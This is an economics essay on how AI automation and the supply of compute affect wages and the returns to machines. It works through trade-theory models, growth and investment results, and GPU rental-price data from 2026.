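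With a higher elasticity, spending on software rises and software firms try to expand. They need more machines per worker than care firms can release, which pushes the rental rate up and the wage down. With a lower elasticity, software firms release more machines per worker than care firms will take on at the old wage and rental rate, so the rental rate falls. If the consumers' elasticity is a little under 0.4 and firms in both industries have an elasticity of 0.3, the price falls by 15%, as in the table's last row.

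Jones's two effects give the same dividing line. A 10% neutral gain in software frees 7% of the country's compute and 2% of its workers. This acts like a 5% increase in compute per worker, which favors wages. The industry effect works against wages and equals 5% times the consumers' elasticity, so the two effects cancel when that elasticity is 1.

Baldwin, Haaland and Venables (2021), in *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium*, found that the same threshold determines whether an industry gains or loses jobs. A technology that makes both labor and capital more productive in one industry draws workers and capital into that industry if the demand elasticity is above 1, and drives both out if it is below 1. An industry can therefore lose jobs even when the technology does not replace specific workers, because customers buy only a little more of its product when the price falls.

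### Automation in software and in care

Suppose instead that, at the old wage and rental rate, AI reduces the labor needed for a unit of software by 10% and leaves the machine-hours unchanged. Labor is 30% of the cost, so software becomes 3% cheaper to make. The industry employs 20% of the workforce, so the economy-wide labor saving is 2%. If firms and consumers all have an elasticity of 1, σ is also 1, and the wage falls by 3.5% relative to the rental rate, with 2% from the factor effect and 1.5% from the industry effect.

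In Jones's words, labor loses "on both counts," because firms need fewer workers and the industry that has become more productive mostly uses machines. A higher consumers' elasticity does not prevent the relative wage from falling, because it only strengthens the industry effect.

If automation reduces the labor needed for each unit of care by 10%, the cost of care falls by 8%. The labor saved is also 8% of the workforce, since care employs 80% of all workers. The factor effect lowers the relative wage, but the industry effect raises it because care firms need mostly labor to expand. With all elasticities at 1, the relative wage falls by 4%, but it would rise if the consumers' elasticity were above 2.

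In care, the relative price falls both because the industry becomes more productive and because the labor it uses becomes cheaper. In software, higher productivity lowers the relative price, but compute also becomes more expensive relative to labor, which raises it. With elasticities of 1, software's relative price falls by only about 1.3%, less than half of the 3% saving in cost. With elasticities of 0.3 for firms and 0.5 for consumers, it rises by about 1%. A rising relative price for AI-intensive goods would therefore not show that AI had failed to make their production more efficient.

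Automation usually also requires more machines. If the new method uses 10% less labor per unit of software but 2% more compute, the cost saving shrinks from 3% to 1.6%. The relative wage falls by 4.2% instead of 3.5%, because demand rises for machines and falls for workers. This kind of automation redistributes more income than it creates.

AI could also make one factor more productive in every industry. If better algorithms let each machine do 10% more work, the economy in effect has 10% more compute. With an economy-wide elasticity of 1, the real wage rises by about 4%, as it did when companies built 10% more machines. Total capital income also rises by roughly 4%, but this increase goes to the owners of existing machines because no new ones were built.

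The same applies to workers if AI makes each of them 10% more productive in both industries. In the model of Baldwin and colleagues, when one factor becomes more productive, the other always gains, but the more productive factor gains only if it is easy enough to find uses for its additional work. In the closed software-and-care economy, the real wage rises if the economy-wide elasticity is above 0.4, which is capital's share of income. At an elasticity of 0.3, making every worker 10% more productive would lower the real wage by about 4%. The same amount of compute would be spread over more effective labor, and the value of each unit of work would fall by a larger proportion than the work done per hour rises.

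Baldwin and colleagues note that task-based models, in which machines take over particular tasks from people, can have a similar mathematical form. But those models often have only one industry, so they have no industry effect.

### When a relative loss becomes a real loss

A fall in the wage relative to the rental rate does not by itself make workers poorer. With constant technology, the changes in real pay averaged zero when weighted by income shares. If better technology lets a closed economy produce 4% more from the same inputs, they must average 4%. Using *w* and *r* for the real wage and the real rental rate, with labor earning 60% of income,

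0.6 ŵ + 0.4 r̂ = productivity growth.

Rearranging gives

real wage growth = productivity growth + capital's share × (ŵ − r̂).

With productivity growth of 4% and a capital share of 40%, the real wage falls only if the wage drops by more than 10% relative to the rental rate. If it drops by exactly 10%, owners of compute receive all the gains and real wages don't change. For example, if initial total income was 100, wages remain 60 out of a new total of 104, so the labor share falls from 60% to a little under 58%. Real wages could still rise if the labor share fell by less than this.

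The two kinds of automation differ more on this condition than in their effect on relative pay. Automation in software lowered the relative wage by 3.5%, and automation in care lowered it by 4%. Software accounts for 40% of the economy, so a 3% cost saving there raises overall productivity by only 1.2%, and the real wage falls by 0.2%. The 8% saving in care raises overall productivity by 4.8%, and the real wage rises by 3.2%.

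Workers do worse when AI displaces labor without saving much money, because there is little productivity growth to offset the fall in their relative pay. In the case where software firms also need 2% more compute, overall productivity rises by 0.6% and the real wage falls by about 1%.

A neutral gain in software is much less likely to hurt wage earners. In the closed economy, it lowers the real wage only if the consumers' elasticity is above 2 plus three times the firms' elasticity, or above 5 if the firms' elasticity is 1. An elasticity that high is plausible between two similar programs, but much less so between software and care.

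The condition applies to a closed economy or to the world as a whole. A trading country also gains or loses when the prices of its exports and imports change. If it exports much of its software, part of the benefit of cheaper software goes to foreign buyers.

### Leamer, Krugman and the question of world prices

In the 1990s, economists argued over whether technology or trade had widened the gap between the wages of skilled and unskilled Americans. The same theory applies to these two kinds of labor as to capital and labor. *Trade, Wages and Revolving Door Ideas*, a 1994 paper by Leamer, criticized the debate for misusing or ignoring the basic theorems of international trade. In Leamer's approach, a country takes world prices as given, so who gains depends on which industry becomes more productive. Whether the technology saves skilled or unskilled labor matters only through its effect on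 each industry's costs.

In *Growing World Trade* (1995), Paul Krugman questioned whether economists should assume that a new technology arrives in one country facing given world prices, rather than in many countries at once that together form a nearly closed economy. The two approaches can give "radically different predictions." *Technology, trade and factor prices* (2000) develops the second approach, in which factor bias is irrelevant only if the innovating country is too small to affect world prices and no other country adopts the technology. Neither condition held for the rich countries, so factor bias mattered.

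Krugman (1996), in *But For, As If, and So What*, observed that most participants in the debate accepted the same theory and much of the same evidence, but disagreed about what it means to say that trade or technology "caused" a change in pay. Because the rich countries produced most of the world's output, a change in their collective technology was bound to affect world prices. Krugman accused the critics of treating the thought experiments that economists use for teaching as if they were the models themselves.

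Both positions are special cases of Jones's formula. In a small open economy, σ_D and σ are both infinite. The factor effect is divided by σ, so it falls to zero, but the industry effect remains because σ_D grows along with σ. With finite elasticities, both effects remain.

At fixed world prices, a 3% cost saving in software lowers the wage by 1.2%, whether it comes from using less labor or less compute. In a closed economy with elasticities of 1, the same saving lowers the real wage by 0.2% if it comes from using less labor and raises it by 1.8% if it comes from using less compute.

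The real wage can rise in one setting and fall in the other. In the table, "low elasticities" means 0.3 for firms and 0.5 for consumers.

| Technological change | Fixed world prices | Closed economy, elasticities of 1 | Closed economy, low elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 10% more output from the same inputs | −4% | +4% | +7% |
| Software: 10% less labor per unit | −1.2% | −0.2% | −2% |
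| Care: 10% less labor per unit | +11% | +3% | −2% |

Care automation is the best of the three for workers in a small country that innovates alone, since the country can sell all the additional care abroad. If the whole world automates care and buyers want little more of it, displaced workers can find work only at a lower wage. A neutral productivity gain in software hurts workers in a small country that innovates alone, but helps workers if the gain is worldwide and buyers want little more software.

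Leamer did allow for prices to respond. *In Search of Stolper-Samuelson Effects on U.S. Wages* calculated that if product prices had not responded at all to American productivity growth in the 1970s, nonproduction workers' earnings would have had to double and production workers' earnings would have had to fall by 60%. American wages changed far less than that. The calculation is therefore a reason not to hold prices fixed when productivity changes across a large economy, even though it comes from the side of the debate that put the most weight on the sector where productivity rises.

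### Which case fits AI?

AI is closer to Krugman's case because developers sell the same models in many countries at once, and a technique that one company publishes can soon be in use elsewhere. If most of the countries that produce software become more productive together, they cannot all sell the additional output at the old price. A neutral productivity gain in software then lowers the wage only if demand is elastic, even though the fall looked like a natural consequence of the Stolper-Samuelson theorem.

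But adoption will not be equally fast everywhere, and a country with a head start can take sales from others. Baldwin and colleagues give a formula for the demand elasticity that adopters face:

elasticity facing adopters = [consumers' elasticity + (1 − adopters' share) × other producers' supply elasticity] / adopters' share.

The adopters' share is their share of world output of the good. As the price falls, consumers everywhere buy more and producers without the technology cut back, so the adopters gain market share. Suppose that the elasticities of consumer demand, other producers' supply and substitution between inputs are all 1. With care's price unchanged, a 10% neutral productivity gain in software would have the following results in the adopting countries.

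| Adopters' share of world software | Elasticity they face | Software's price | Wage | Rental rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | −1.8% | −3.3% | +13% |
| 50% | 3 | −6.7% | −1.3% | +5% |
| 100% | 1 | −10% | 0% | 0% |

With these numbers, machine owners in the countries that adopt early earn a premium that shrinks as the technology spreads. Wages in dollars return to their starting level, and workers end up better off because software is cheaper. A study of the first few years in a leading country could therefore find a fall in real wages that would not last.

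Leamer's thought experiment is still the right one for studying how a small country's own decision to adopt AI affects its workers. In an example where every other country has adopted AI and the world price of software has fallen by 10%, adopting it too raises the country's real wage and real rental rate by 4% each. If the country refuses but continues to make both goods, its wage rises 4% and its rental rate falls 16% in dollars. Because software is also cheaper, workers gain 8% in real terms and owners of compute lose 12%.

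Workers in that country therefore do better if it stays out, although the country as a whole gives up a 4% increase in income. Their real wage would also fall by 4% if it were the only country to adopt. Whether or not other countries adopt, adoption at home lowers the real wage by 4 percentage points and raises the real rental rate by 16. Yet workers everywhere are better off if all countries adopt than if none do. In this model, it could serve a worker's interests both to oppose AI at home and to support it worldwide. Staying out would be harder to sustain in practice, since few companies would keep replacing machines that earned so much less than before.

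Services that are not traded internationally are another reason to look beyond the two goods. People often expect these services to provide jobs for workers displaced by technology. Baldwin and colleagues add such a service to their model and assume that people spend a constant share of income on it. Suppose labor accounts for 80% of the service's cost and earns 60% of the economy's income. If the wage falls by 20% relative to the rental rate, as it does at fixed prices after the 10% software gain, output of the service grows by 4%.

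The service takes in some workers, but it does not raise their wage in a small country that still makes both traded goods, because those goods determine pay. It can help more when world prices respond, because drawing workers away from the traded industries then partly offsets the labor that the new technology has released.

If AI fits the worldwide case, forecasts of its effect on wages need an estimate of its factor bias, which is hard to observe. In the wage debate, economists mostly inferred that technology favored educated workers from the simultaneous rise in those workers' relative pay and employment. Krugman (2000), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, found this explanation better than the alternatives but was uneasy about such indirect evidence. The paper describes a labor market in which employers use degrees to identify able workers. As more able people get degrees,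 employers think less of everyone without one, and the pay and employment of the less educated both fall relative to those of graduates. Someone with data only on education and wages would see what looked like a technology that favors skill, even though no technology had changed. The same caution would apply if data from firms that use AI showed compute spending and its returns rising relative to the wage bill.

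## Do workers gain once more compute can be built?

All the wage losses described so far occurred in economies with a fixed stock of compute. But companies can build more compute. When its rental rate rises, they have a reason to add machines, which compete with the existing ones. Much of the gain that first goes to owners of compute can then pass to workers.

### What a machine has to earn

Someone who buys a machine needs it to earn the interest that the money would have earned elsewhere, plus the value that the machine loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. If people are free to build more machines, then in the long run

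rental rate = price of a machine × (interest rate + depreciation rate).

Suppose a machine costs $70,000, the interest rate is 5% and the machine loses 20% of its value each year. It has to bring in $17,500 a year to cover interest and depreciation, or about $2 an hour around the clock. When the world price of software rose from $100 to $110, the rental rate rose to $2.32 and the wage fell from $20 to $19.20. At $2.32 an hour, the machine brings in 29% of its price each year, or 9% after depreciation, so anyone who can borrow at 5% makes money by buying another one.

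In a small country that makes both goods, extra machines do not lower the rental rate until the care industry has closed and the country imports its care. Investment then continues until the rate falls back to $2. At that rate, the compute in a unit of software costs $70, which leaves $40 of the $110 price for 1.5 hours of labor, or a wage of $26.67 an hour.

| | Software's price rises to $110 | Software's price falls to $90 |
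|---|---|---|
| Wage with the old stock of compute | $19.20 | $20.80 |
| Wage after the stock adjusts | $26.67 | $20.00 |
| Rental rate with the old stock | $2.32 | $1.68 |
| Rental rate after the stock adjusts | $2.00 | $2.00 |

With the rental rate back where it started, software's cost equation becomes 0.3 ŵ = 10%, so the wage rises by a third. The magnified gain goes to labor, the input that can't be built. Richard Baldwin's objection to the Stolper-Samuelson theorem was about this kind of case.

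If care has to be provided locally, the industry survives and the price of care rises to about $127, because care workers now earn $26.67 too. An hour's wage still buys 5% more care and 21% more software than it did at the start.

When software becomes cheaper, owners stop replacing machines that earn only $1.68 an hour. The stock of compute shrinks until the software industry closes, and the wage returns to $20. Workers can still buy cheaper software, but they lose the 4% raise they had at first.

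Labor's share of income can fall even when wages rise. After the price rise, the country that imports its care ends up with 3.5 times as many machines and an hourly wage that is a third higher. Wages are then $8,000 of a total income of $22,000, so labor's share falls from 60% to 36%. Four-fifths of the $14,000 in income from the machines only pays for replacing them.

The same reasoning applies to new technology in the world as a whole. The changes in real pay, weighted by income shares, add up to productivity growth. If investment brings the rental rate back to its old level in terms of goods, wages receive the entire gain:

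0.6 ŵ = productivity growth.

| Technological change | Real wage, fixed compute, elasticities of 1 | Real wage, fixed compute, low elasticities | Real wage after investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 10% more output from the same inputs | +4% | +7% | +7% |
| Software: 10% less labor per unit | −0.2% | −2% | +2% |
| Care: 10% less labor per unit | +3% | −2% | +8% |

The elasticities, which determined who gained when compute was fixed, no longer affect the wage. But the last column assumes that a machine costs as many goods as before and that the interest rate has not changed.

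### Caselli and Manning's results

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) work out how general this result is, using an economy with any number of goods and types of worker. They assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate. They also assume that rich and poor consumers divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, and at first that the number of workers of each type is fixed. A new technology may change the mix of inputs in any way, provided that, at given wages and prices, it lowers the cost of at least one good and raises the cost of none. They compare steady states, in which the economy has fully adjusted to its technology.

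Under these assumptions, better technology raises the average real wage if investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even if they do, at least one type of worker gains. If people can move freely between occupations, so that wage differences only compensate for longer training or unpleasant work, all wages rise together.

The proof is short when there is one good and one type of worker. Under constant returns and competition, payments to inputs use up all of output, so

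total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital.

A new technology changes output directly, and it also leads firms to use different amounts of materials and capital. For small changes, those adjustments don't affect what is left for labor, because firms already use materials and capital up to the point where one more unit adds exactly what it costs. The entire direct gain in output therefore goes to wages. If output is 100 and capital costs 40, a technology that produces 104 from the same inputs leaves 64 for workers instead of 60.

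The argument holds even if the technology makes labor less useful at the old wages and prices. Caselli and Manning consider it misleading to judge a technology by this initial effect on labor demand, because prices, wages and outputs change afterwards.

Their proof that some workers must gain resembles the argument behind the magnification effect. It starts with the good whose price has risen most. The cost of making that good is a weighted average of wages and the prices of other goods, including machines, and none of those prices has risen faster than its own. If every wage had risen more slowly than the good's price, its cost would have too, and competition rules that out. At least one wage must therefore have kept up with the price of every good, and must have risen faster if technology lowered the cost of making the good whose price rose most.

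The published version, *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), calls it "unlikely" that new technology would lower the wages of all workers, whereas the working paper ruled this out under its assumptions. Neither version implies that most workers gain, because large gains for a few can raise the average wage. Taxing the winners' wages could in principle compensate the losers.

### When machines become more expensive

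The condition on investment goods matters because capital has to earn a return on its price. Caselli and Manning construct a case in which the condition fails. One group of workers makes consumer goods, another makes machines, and nobody can switch. New technology makes machines much more productive in the consumer industry but doesn't raise productivity in the industry that builds them. Because the number of machine builders is fixed, the stock of machines cannot grow, so their price rises instead.

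Suppose interest and depreciation are each 5% a year and a fifth of all machines are used to build other machines. The consumer industry makes 100 units of goods, and all the machines together are worth 400. The new technology raises output to 104 and the value of the same machines to 600.

| In units of consumer goods | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in the consumer industry | 68 | 56 |
| Wages of machine builders | 12 | 18 |
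| All wages | 80 | 74 |
| Owners' income after depreciation | 20 | 30 |

Average wages fall by 7.5%, although machine builders earn 50% more. The counterexample was not meant to be realistic, and data cited in the paper show that investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. So did AI chips through 2024, after adjusting for quality. But a shortage of people or factories that can make chips would make the economy more like the counterexample.

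### Interest rates, scarce inputs and markups

If new technology raises the interest rate, owners of capital keep part of the gain permanently. With productivity growth of 4% and capital earning 40% of income, a 10% rise in the rental rate of capital gives them the whole gain. For compute that loses 20% of its value a year, the interest rate would have to rise from 5% to 7.5% for this to happen. For a building that loses 2% a year, a rise from 5% to 5.7% would be enough. Wages are therefore less exposed to interest rates when capital loses value quickly, as chips do.

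Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology should raise the interest rate. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply one. In a standard growth model, households save more whenever the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which they discount the future, and they continue until the two are equal. Moll and his coauthors add a yearly chance that a household loses or spends its whole fortune, for example because an investment fails or someone dies without leaving the money to their children. Households then have to keep rebuilding wealth out of their wages, and they do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. The long-run return becomes

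discount rate + (chance of losing one's wealth × dislike of uneven consumption × capital's net share of income).

Automation raises capital's share of income, so it permanently raises the return on wealth. If fortunes disappear often enough, so much of the productivity gain goes to that higher return that the average wage falls.

In their numerical example, automation raises capital's gross share of income from 34.5% to 43% between 1980 and 2014, as happened in the United States. It cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 30% but raises overall productivity by only 2.5%. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. Average wages are 3% lower in 2020 than they would have been without automation, and 1% lower in the long run. In the standard model, the same technology raises wages in the long run.

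Interest rates on government bonds fell over this period, which seems to contradict the theory. Moll and colleagues respond that the relevant return is the one on everything investors own, including businesses and shares, and they estimate that it rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980. Automation does not raise the return on wealth in every such model, though. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also has households with unequal wealth, but in one of its cases automation increases output, consumption and the capital stock, and the larger stock lowers the return on investment.

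Workers may also have to share the gains with the owners of an input that nobody can produce. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth needed to make robots. For AI, it could be a site with a large supply of electricity. Suppose workers receive 60 of an income of 100, owners of compute 30 and owners of such sites 10. If technology adds 4 and compute earns no more per machine than before, workers and site owners divide the 4 between them. If the site owners' income rose by 40%, they would receive all 4 and workers would gain nothing.

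Market power has a similar effect only if it grows. When firms charge a constant percentage above cost, at least one type of worker still gains from better technology. If margins widen as the technology spreads, which might happen with a dominant AI supplier, the extra profit reduces that gain. In the one-good example, an increase in profits from zero to 4 would eliminate it.

The results also depend on labor being scarce. If machines could do everything people do, companies could in effect manufacture workers. Caselli and Manning calculate that wages and the prices of all goods would then fall to zero in a steady state, so we can infer little from this about what workers could buy. Reaching that state would take time, and their method does not describe the transition.

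### The years before wages recover

Comparing steady states also leaves out how long workers have to wait to gain. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, calculated the wait in a model with two kinds of capital. "Robots," which include AI, substitute for workers. Traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary equipment, makes both robots and workers more productive. Workers spend everything they earn, so only capitalists save.

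At first, the amounts of robots and traditional capital are fixed. Better robots then lower the wage if the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and the combined work of robots and workers, divided by traditional capital's share of costs. The paper sets these at 0.5 and 35%, which gives a threshold of about 1.4. It assumes that the elasticity between robots and workers is at least 2.5, so the wage falls.

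The returns on both kinds of capital rise, so capitalists invest. As traditional capital accumulates, it raises the value of workers again. In the long run, the return on each kind of capital falls back to the level that just covers interest and depreciation, and the wage ends up higher than it began, for the same reason as in Caselli and Manning's proof. The table gives the long-run changes with and without growth in traditional capital.

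| Elasticity between robots and workers | Rise in robot productivity | Real wage, traditional capital fixed | Real wage, traditional capital grows | Output, traditional capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | −11% | +24% | +71% |
| 5 | 50% | −9% | +8% | +47% |
| 10 | 30% | −11% | +12% | +202% |

In the scenario in the first row, the wage stays below its starting level for twenty years. The high return on robots initially draws investment away from traditional capital, which shrinks by 4% in the first five years and takes fourteen years to recover. Labor's share of income eventually falls from 61% to 44%. Over the whole path, with later years given less weight, workers are about 1% worse off, even though their wage ends up 24% higher. Capitalists are almost 24% better off.

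In the variants that Berg and colleagues tried, the period of low wages lasted from twelve years to more than fifty. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, it never ends. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' wages fall by 26% to 56% in the long run, while skilled wages rise by 56% to 157%.

These durations are not forecasts for AI. The elasticity between robots and workers was not based on direct estimates, and the choice of adjustment costs was partly an educated guess. But the mechanism suggests that wages may not recover quickly even if data centers are built quickly. For wages to recover, the capital that workers use has to grow, and AI investment can compete with it for savings.

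### When more capital leads to more automation

In the models above, technology improves for reasons unrelated to the amount of capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, asks what happens if abundant capital changes which technologies people develop. With technology held constant, more capital per worker raises the competitive wage or leaves it unchanged. But when machines are plentiful, developers can earn more from technology that gives machines a larger role in production, and this automation may lower the wage.

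One of his examples uses the production function

output = (1 − θ) × labor^(1−θ) × capital^θ,

where θ measures how far production is automated. The developer chooses the θ that makes output as large as possible. If capital per worker rises from 4 to 6 in the model's units and θ stays the same, the wage rises by 12%. If the developer responds, θ goes from 0.28 to 0.44, output per worker rises by 16% and the wage falls by 10%. The effect reverses once capital per worker exceeds about 7.4. By then, automation has already gone so far that a little more of it displaces few workers, and the direct benefit of having more capital is larger.

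The wage can fall in this way because one company develops the technology and others employ the workers. If every firm chose its own technology and its choice affected nobody else, more capital could not lower the wage. The AI industry looks more like the first case, because a few developers design models that many employers use.

Acemoglu also builds a growth model in which developers both automate work and make labor more productive. Wages rise over time, as they did for most of the twentieth century. But if people start to save a larger fraction of their income, wages immediately fall below the path they would have followed, and they grow more slowly in the long run. With fixed technology, more saving would raise wages instead. The result holds only if abundant capital leads to much more automation and that automation saves little money. It is not known whether real economies meet these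 conditions, and Acemoglu lists measuring how technology responds to abundant capital as a task for future research.

### Automating the first job of a career

Experience is another input that takes time to produce, and people often acquire it by doing junior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models workers who live for two periods. They can work in a "modern" sector, where they must be juniors before they can become seniors, or in a "traditional" sector, where they earn the same wage at any age. Markets are competitive, and workers can borrow and choose their careers freely.

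Suppose juniors earn $33 and seniors $67 for each unit of work, and a machine can now do the junior work for $30. The junior wage falls to $30. Cheaper junior work makes seniors more valuable, so their wage rises to about $70. A worker's total career earnings stay roughly the same, but more of the money comes later. If savings double with interest between the junior and senior periods, the career is now worth about 2% less to someone starting out. Some young people choose the traditional sector instead, and a generation later there are fewer experienced workers.

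Automation that is only slightly cheaper than junior workers therefore reduces output in the long run. It saves almost nothing, and the people who change careers would have produced more over their lifetimes in the modern sector. Larger cost savings outweigh this loss. Caselli and Manning's results do not cover this case, because they assume either that the number of workers of each type is fixed or that people can change occupations at fixed relative wages.

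The losses would be hard to see at first. Output rises when companies adopt the technology because the existing seniors are still working. It falls only when the next generation replaces them. The existing seniors gain the most, because they receive the higher senior wage without having had the lower junior one. Asriyan and colleagues show that any policy that prevented the fall in output would make someone worse off.

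The evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce became older on average and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In the model, fitted to the American economy with realistic cost savings, robots raise total output, counting what people produce outside the labor market. But so many people leave the labor force that almost none of the gain appears in GDP. Whether AI has the same effect depends on which tasks it takes over. In the model, automating senior tasks makes these careers more attractive and raises output.

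### How quickly can the supply of compute grow?

Workers gain in the way Caselli and Manning describe only if investment brings a machine's rental rate down to the cost of owning it. Rental prices for AI processors show how far this has happened. If companies could add compute quickly at a constant cost, higher demand would increase the number of machines without changing the rental rate.

The rental rate rose in 2026. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported in April that renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than two months earlier. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Most people in the industry had expected rents on the older H100 and H200 chips to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived.

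The H100 is a useful test because it is the same machine from month to month, so better quality cannot explain a higher price. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported in September that the H100's hourly rental price had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month, four years after its release. Companies that could not get enough of the newer chips were apparently renting it instead. Existing owners of H100s therefore earned more from them without doing anything, which is an economic rent due to scarcity.

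These prices are imprecise. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53, which is 29% higher. Comparing one index in September with another in October could easily show a rise or fall that never happened. The increase for Blackwell chips is probably too large to be explained by a switch between indexes. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell model, at $9.52 an hour in late November, more than twice the April figure.

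There are also signs that supply is catching up with demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late 2026, after years in which the industry had assumed demand was insatiable. The theory predicts a surplus after a period of high rents, but a temporary drop in demand would also produce one. Rental prices were also still rising for some chips. In the last full week of November, the B300 became 5.7% cheaper to rent, while the B200, H100 and H200 became more expensive.

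The rent needed to make building more chips worthwhile also depends on how long they last. If a $70,000 machine loses its value evenly over three years and interest is 5%, it must earn about $27,000 in its first year. If it lasts nine years, about $11,000 is enough. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips dating from 2020. Some financial analysts had criticized companies for spreading the cost of chips over as long as six years. Longer lives lower the rent investors need, which in the long run leaves more for wages.

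Less encouragingly for workers, Tom's Hardware attributes the old chips' continued profitability to limits on electricity and to older facilities. Chip factories can raise their output, but the extra chips can't be used without electricity, memory and cooling. As long as electricity is the bottleneck, part of the gain from AI goes to whoever controls sites that already have it. Companies can build power plants and grid connections, so this scarcity shouldn't last as long as that of a rare mineral, but it may still take years to end. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand for compute will exceed supply through 2029.

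## What happens to wages when compute can do the same work as people?

The magnification effect requires two factors whose pay can move in opposite directions. The wage and the rental rate can do this in the software-and-care economy because workers do things that machines cannot. But if AI lets compute do the same job as a person, nobody will pay the person more than the compute costs to rent.

### Replacing a worker at a fixed rate

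Suppose that ten machine-hours of compute can do whatever a worker does in an hour, in either industry. At a rental rate of $2, the replacement costs $20, which is exactly the wage. The economy now has an additional condition:

wage ≤ 10 × rental rate.

The two sides are equal whenever machines and people do the same work side by side.

The world price of software falls from $100 to $90, while care stays at $100. When machines couldn't replace people, this raised the wage to $20.80 and lowered the rental rate to $1.68. But at that rate ten machine-hours would cost only $16.80, less than the hourly wage, so care firms start renting machines instead of hiring people. Their demand pushes the rental rate back up to $2, and at that rate software costs more to make than it sells for. The software industry closes, the country imports its software, and half of the country's 2,000 machine-hours go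 to doing people's work in care.

| Software at $90 | Machines cannot replace workers | Ten machine-hours replace an hour of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $20.80 | $20.00 |
| Rental rate | $1.68 | $2.00 |
| Total wages | $6,240 | $6,000 |
| Total compute income | $3,360 | $4,000 |

The country as a whole is richer when machines can replace workers, but workers lose their 4% raise. An hour's wage and a machine-hour's rental both buy 11% more software than before the price fell, and the same amount of care, so workers and owners of compute benefit equally from cheap software. If the wage and the rental rate always change by the same percentage, the cost of every good changes by that percentage too, whatever its mix of inputs.

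The condition only puts a ceiling on wages, because people still cannot do the machines' work. If software's price rises to $110, the rental rate goes to $2.32 and the wage falls to $19.20, as before. Ten machine-hours would cost $23.20, more than the wage, so employers keep the machines in software and the ceiling has no effect. With this stock of compute, workers miss the wage gain from cheaper software but still suffer the loss from more expensive software. The wage and the rental rate would both rise by 10% only if the country had more than 3.5 times as many machines, enough for some to keep doing human work.

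When algorithms improve, capital owners again gain while wage earners lose. If the price of software stays at $90 and five machine-hours become enough to replace an hour of labor, the wage falls to $16.67 and the rental rate for a machine-hour rises to $3.33.

### A ceiling on the pay for office work

*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu 2026) applies the same condition to tasks such as summarizing documents or writing routine code. The ceiling on an hour's pay is the cost of renting the compute an AI agent needs to match one hour of human work. Zhu assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and that a leading model uses one chip-hour per hour of work. If the agent and the person are equally productive, the ceiling is $2 an hour. For tasks that a small model can do with a twentieth of the compute, it is 10 cents. Across all of Zhu's cases, the ceiling ranges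 from 5 cents to $10.

These figures use prices from 2024 and 2025 and assume a round number for compute per hour of work. They are also far below what office workers earn. Either employers have been slow to adjust, or they pay mostly for things AI does not fully replace. Zhu compares a junior paralegal, who might spend 80% of the day on replaceable tasks, with a senior litigator, who might spend 30%. The ceiling applies only to those tasks, so the litigator's pay could rise as document review becomes cheaper.

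Anything that makes compute more expensive raises the ceiling on wages for workers whom compute can replace. Zhu notes that a tax on compute would raise this ceiling, while publicly provided cheap compute would lower it. A chip shortage also raises it, along with the return on existing chips.

Zhu also calculates that halving the compute needed for a task halves the wage ceiling, but this assumes the rental rate stays the same. In the software-and-care economy, the same improvement lowered the wage by only 17%, because each machine could do more and its rental rate rose by two-thirds. Trammell makes a similar point about electricity in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If a robot could do a person's job with one kilowatt-hour, the price of a kilowatt-hour may rise a great deal, so employers might still hire the person.

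The wage equals the price of AI only while employers use both workers and AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), replaceable workers eventually leave the jobs that AI has taken over and help build AI instead. Their pay then depends on how much they add to that work. The wages of workers who do things AI cannot do grow with total output.

### When labor and compute are on the same side

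If the pay of labor and compute moves together, both can lose income to the owners of an input that both need and neither can replace. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this input as a fixed supply of minerals, land or energy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task that people can do.) In their simulation, the owners of the fixed input always receive 10% of total income.

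To put the equations in dollars, suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, and a set of ten machines that can do the same work also earns $20 an hour. A site with a power supply earns its owner $100 an hour. Companies then add machines, but the number of sites stays fixed.

| Total work done by people and machines | Hourly pay of a worker or ten machines | Hourly rent of a site |
|---|---|---|
| Initial amount | $20.00 | $100 |
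| 2 times as much | $18.66 | $187 |
| 10 times as much | $15.89 | $794 |
| 1,000 times as much | $10.02 | $50,119 |

The return on each machine falls along with the wage. Owners of compute as a group still earn much more, because they have many more machines. Workers have nothing to offset the lower wage unless they also own machines or land.

Ordinary capital can temporarily play the same role as land. In a version of Yango's model where AI is a perfect substitute for labor, adding AI lowers both the wage and AI's own rental rate if the stock of buildings and equipment does not grow.

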